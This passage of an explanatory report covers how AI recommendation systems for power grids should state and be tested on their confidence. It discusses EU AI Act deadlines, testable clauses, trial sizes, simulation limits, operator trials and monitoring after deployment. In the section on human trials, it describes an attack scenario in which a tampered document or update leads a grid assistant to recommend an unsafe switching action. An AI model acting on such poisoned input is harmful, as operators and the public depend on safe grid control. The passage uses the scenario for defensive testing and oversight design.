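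The high-risk duties also start later than planned. The copy of *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The Annex III duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The Omnibus cites late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that assess compliance as the reasons. Until December 2027, a grid company has to rely on its contract, rather than Articles 13 to 15, to make a supplier disclose how well calibrated its system is.

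### Guidance for particular sectors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to the requirement. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes systems that assist a person (level 1) from those that work with one as a team (level 2). It discusses monitoring the confidence of a system's output and calls for training and instructions that tell users how to handle the results. The paper is only guidance, and the more detailed proposals on AI trustworthiness that EASA published for consultation in November 2025 are not binding until EASA or the EU adopts them.

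Grid companies and railways must already follow safety rules, whether or not they use AI. The EU's system operation guideline, which is a binding regulation despite its name, requires transmission companies to check the grid against possible outages. European railways must use a common safety method to assess the risks of significant changes, which could include a new dispatching assistant. Neither rule specifies how software should show its confidence.

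Nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint considerations for AI systems in 2024. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other partners published principles for AI in industrial control systems, including human oversight and safe failure. Both documents are advisory. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, finds that existing frameworks offer useful principles but limited help with old equipment, continuous operation, supplier-controlled models and safety-critical timing.

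| Text | Status | Confidence for each recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Binding for high-risk grid systems from December 2027 | Not required |
| AI Act recitals | Explanation of the law | Not required |
| EU grid operation and railway safety rules | Binding now | Not addressed |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Covers monitoring of output confidence |
| EASA proposals of 2025 | Proposed | No duty until adopted |
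| Nuclear and industrial control papers | Advice | No binding rule |

Guidance can also become out of date. AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, has a detailed guideline on Article 14, but it refers to the Act's June 2024 text. Readers need to check the guideline's dates and definitions against the amended version.

### Clauses that a test can fail

A requirement such as "The system shall give operators appropriate confidence information" is hard to test because almost any display could satisfy it. The clauses below are more specific examples for a grid assistant. They don't come from any law or standard, and each company would need to adjust the numbers.

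| Subject | Illustrative clause | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Named event | Every percentage names the action, the equipment, the limit and the latest start time | Any test screen shows a percentage without them |
| Time horizon | The claim covers the two hours after the action takes effect | The records cannot settle whether the event occurred in that period |
| Calibration | In each listed situation, actions with a stated failure probability of 3% fail less than 5% of the time | More than 22 of 630 fail in any situation |
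| Usefulness | Confidence has a better Brier score than always stating the situation's average success rate | The score is equal or worse |
| Expected impact | The system compares each option with doing nothing, using the same scenarios | The average error against a full simulation exceeds 10% of the average impact |
| Interval coverage | The 90% ranges for line loading contain the true value in 87–93% of cases and average no more than 15 points wide | Either figure is outside its limit over 400 cases |
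| Tail risk | The average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios is within 20% of a much larger reference simulation | The difference exceeds 20% in any test case |
| Confidence unavailable | Within 10 seconds of losing a necessary input, the screen replaces the percentage with "not available" and the reason | An old or default number stays on the screen |
| Abstention | The system declines to recommend in at most 10% of cases in each situation | It declines more often |
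| Logging | The log holds everything the operator saw, the decision and the outcome | An engineer cannot rebuild the screen for any one of 100 random cases |

The situations might be calm weather, a storm warning, high forecast load and a line out for maintenance. The company should define them before the test, because otherwise a supplier could explain away each failure by putting it in a new category.

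In the running example, the 5% limit is the break-even point between option A (switching a substation) and option B (rescheduling generation). A company with different costs should use its own break-even point. The usefulness clause rules out a system that always states the average, and the abstention clause stops a supplier from passing the storm test by declining the difficult cases.

The coverage clause is fair only if it is tested on enough cases. With 400 independent cases, a system with exactly 90% coverage would land between 87% and 93% about 95% of the time. But a system with true coverage of 88% would also land in that range, and so pass, about three times in four. A company that couldn't tolerate 88% would need more cases or a tighter limit.

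The tail-risk clause mainly tests the simulation. For option A, where the true figure is 600,000 euros, an estimate from 1,000 scenarios could easily fall anywhere between about 390,000 and 810,000 euros by chance. With about 3,100 scenarios, the estimate would usually be within 20% of the true figure. Real outcomes can't provide this check, because operators see only one course of events for each decision.

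### How many trials are enough?

The simplest acceptance test runs a number of trials and allows no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Highest failure rate the test supports | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
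| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 |

The 95% here describes the test, not the confidence the system displays. A system with a failure rate above 3% would complete 99 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour, the same calculation gives a test of about 300,000 hours, or 34 years.

A test that allows no failures is easy to describe but often rejects good systems. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing 99 trials, and less than a 2% chance if it has to pass separately in four operating situations. Letting the supplier add trials after a failure makes it easier for worse systems to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 3% passes the original test 4.9% of the time, but 7.5% of the time if the supplier may add 58 trials after a single failure and pass if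 there are no more failures. The company should therefore fix the test plan in advance.

This is why the calibration clause uses 630 cases and allows 22 failures. A system that fails 5% of the time would pass less than 5% of the time. One that fails 3% of the time, matching its stated rate, would pass about 80% of the time, but it would pass in all four situations only about 41% of the time. A system with a true failure rate of 2% would pass all four about 98% of the time, so a supplier needs a true rate somewhat below the stated one to be confident of passing.

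All of these figures assume independent cases. Ninety-nine recommendations from a single afternoon share the same weather, the same outages and probably the same forecast error. If each of n cases belongs to a group of m similar cases, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the useful sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the system makes ten recommendations a day for 99 days and cases from the same day have a correlation of 0.5, the 990 cases provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. The company should therefore spread the test over many days, seasons and grid layouts.

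*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, reports that changes to air traffic systems often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident. Suppose an assistant makes 40 recommendations a day for three weeks. If all 840 were independent successes, they would support a failure rate of at most about 0.36%. But a period without an incident is weaker evidence, because a controller may correct a failed recommendation before it causes one.

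### What simulation can and cannot supply

If a control room receives 50 storm recommendations a year, it needs more than 12 years to collect 630. A simulator can produce them in days. It can also repeat the same storm with different actions, test rejected recommendations, freeze a meter's reading and disconnect two lines at once without risk to customers.

However, a simulation is evidence about the real grid only to the extent that the two agree. A recommended action can fail in reality in two ways. It may fail in the simulator too, or it may succeed there but fail on the real grid. The real failure rate is therefore no higher than

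simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulator wrongly predicts success

Suppose a system passes 2,995 simulated trials without a failure, which supports a simulated failure rate of at most 0.1%. Engineers then replay 99 comparable real switching operations and find no case in which the simulator wrongly predicted success, which supports a mismatch rate of at most 3%. Together, the tests support a real failure rate of at most 3.1%, with at least 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. Another million simulations could reduce this figure by only 0.1 percentage points, so the company would learn more from replaying more real operations.

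Even a good simulator leaves out some operating conditions. Thapa and colleagues point out that security research often assumes offline evaluation and controlled test environments, while infrastructure companies must deal with continuous operation, old equipment and incomplete measurements. They want evidence that an AI-supported process stays within set limits and can recover when data are missing, conditions have changed or an emergency leaves little time. A company can approach these conditions in stages. After simulation, the assistant could run on live data without showing operators its recommendations. This "shadow" stage would reveal missing inputs, slow calculations and unusual rates of abstention. It wouldn't show whether a recommended action would have worked, unless operators happened to choose the same one.

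### A human trial with wrong recommendations

A system can pass every technical test and still lead operators to poor decisions. The GridOptions study could not check for this because none of its tasks contained a poor recommendation. A better trial would put operators in a training simulator and deliberately include recommendations that fail.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight, which suggest three questions for the trial: whether operators can take over when the system reaches its limits, whether they detect and override its errors, and whether the operator and the AI together do better than either alone. To answer the third question, the trial needs some cases without AI advice and a calculation of how the AI would have done if operators had accepted every recommendation.

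The main test should compare the same recommendations with and without the statement of confidence, impact and risk. Each operator can use both displays, in random order and with different but equally difficult cases.

Including enough failures creates a problem. If the system always states 90% confidence and is well calibrated, only 2 of 20 recommendations will fail. Adding more failures at 90% would make the confidence wrong, so the trial would no longer test a calibrated display. A mixture of confidence levels solves this:

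| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 2 |
| 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

A quarter of the recommendations fail, but the stated confidence matches the success rate at every level. Each failure should come with a clue that an attentive operator could find, such as a field crew's report of a faulty breaker, because it would be unfair to blame operators for failures due to chance. Some sound recommendations also need misleading clues, so that operators can't score well by rejecting everything that looks slightly odd.

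Thapa and colleagues provide a good scenario for one of the failures. An attacker tampers with a document or software update that a grid assistant uses, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alerts may accept the recommendation because it looks consistent with normal procedures. The trial could show whether the confidence display makes operators more or less likely to accept it.

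The trial should also reproduce the rest of the job. Mussi and colleagues describe grid decisions that involve field teams and neighbouring companies, with a lead operator chosen in advance. A trial with one person at a quiet desk would leave out the phone calls and the deadline for a decision. Gaube and colleagues identify unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as one way air traffic oversight can fail, so the trial should include teams as well as individuals.

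Before the trial, the company should decide what counts as success. For example, it could require that:

- operators accept fewer of the failing recommendations
- they reject at most five percentage points more of the sound ones
- the average expected cost of their final decisions falls
- they miss no more deadlines than with the plain display.

Finding enough operators will be difficult. Suppose they accept half of the failing recommendations with the plain display and 30% with the new one. If a separate group used each display and every decision were independent, the trial would need about 93 failing recommendations per display to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. With ten failures per operator and a correlation of 0.2 between that operator's decisions, each display would need about 26 operators. Having everyone use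 both displays should reduce this number, because each person is compared with themselves, but it would also mean 80 cases per person, or more than 13 hours at ten minutes each. GridOptions had only eight users when its developers tested it, so several companies would probably have to run a trial together.

A second, shorter session could test whether operators notice when the displayed confidence is wrong, and what they do next. For example, the system might display 90% confidence when only 70% of its recommendations succeed. The researchers should explain the deception afterwards so that operators don't return to work with a false impression of the real system. A trial of a few days can't show how alert operators will be after a year of almost flawless recommendations, but regular simulator training with occasional failures could test that later.

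### Monitoring after deployment

Once the system is in use, operators can catch individual errors but cannot easily notice that the error rate has risen from 3% to 6%. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. It includes a template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene. Teams of co-authors applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The teams did not test whether using the template reduces harm.

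Their air traffic example gives each layer its own staff and powers. The third column below adapts it to displayed confidence:

| Layer | Who does it in air traffic control | What they would check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and supervisors | Does this recommendation fit the radar, the weather and other reports? | Override it, ask someone to verify it, or switch off a function |
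| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers | Do stated probabilities still match outcomes in each situation? | Recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system |
| Compliance | Compliance, safety and audit staff | Did the other layers run their checks and act on the results? | Demand evidence, require corrections or suspend the system |

Engineers can check the systemic layer by adding up the stated failure probabilities and comparing the total with the number of failures. If operators accept 200 recommendations in a month, each with a stated failure probability of 3%, engineers should expect six failures. They might investigate if there are 11 or more. That threshold would cause a false alarm in about 4% of months if the stated probabilities were right, and would detect a true failure rate of 6% in about two-thirds of months. Storms may produce too few cases for a monthly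 check, so engineers would have to combine several months or share records with other companies.

The check covers only accepted recommendations, so engineers should also simulate a random sample of rejected ones and record those results separately. If the failure count exceeds the limit, the company could remove the percentage from the screen while it investigates, but keep showing the recommendation if the action still passes the usual simulation. The company should decide in advance who has the authority to do this.

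Useful monitoring depends on the logs. In the air traffic example, the systems record every action by controllers, including voice communications, and developers analyse which recommendations the controllers accepted and rejected. The systemic layer also uses logs of intermediate calculations, such as the wind estimates behind a predicted flight path. These could show whether a wrong 95% estimate came from a bad wind forecast or from the model. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would miss other responses described by Gaube and colleagues, such as changing the recommendation or asking a pilot to verify something. The log should also include the software version, the alternatives on the screen and the time left to decide in each case.

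Logs can also be used against the operator. If someone overrides a recommendation with 97% confidence and the overload persists, an investigator could treat the percentage as proof of poor judgement. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can make individuals scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. Investigators should judge the decision by what the operator could see and do at the time, including any warning the system did not have. Otherwise, operators may learn to accept high-confidence recommendations to protect themselves, which would defeat the purpose of asking for their approval.

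A provider who expects to recalibrate a system every month should describe the method and the limits in the original documentation. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any changes that the provider determined in advance at the first conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. An unplanned change that affects compliance can count as a "substantial modification". After each recalibration, engineers should repeat the calibration tests on cases they did not use to recalibrate the system.

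The company also needs stricter alarm limits than the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and, for infrastructure, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation. A system whose 3% failures now happen 6% of the time may meet none of these conditions for months, even though operators comparing A with B are already choosing the more expensive option.
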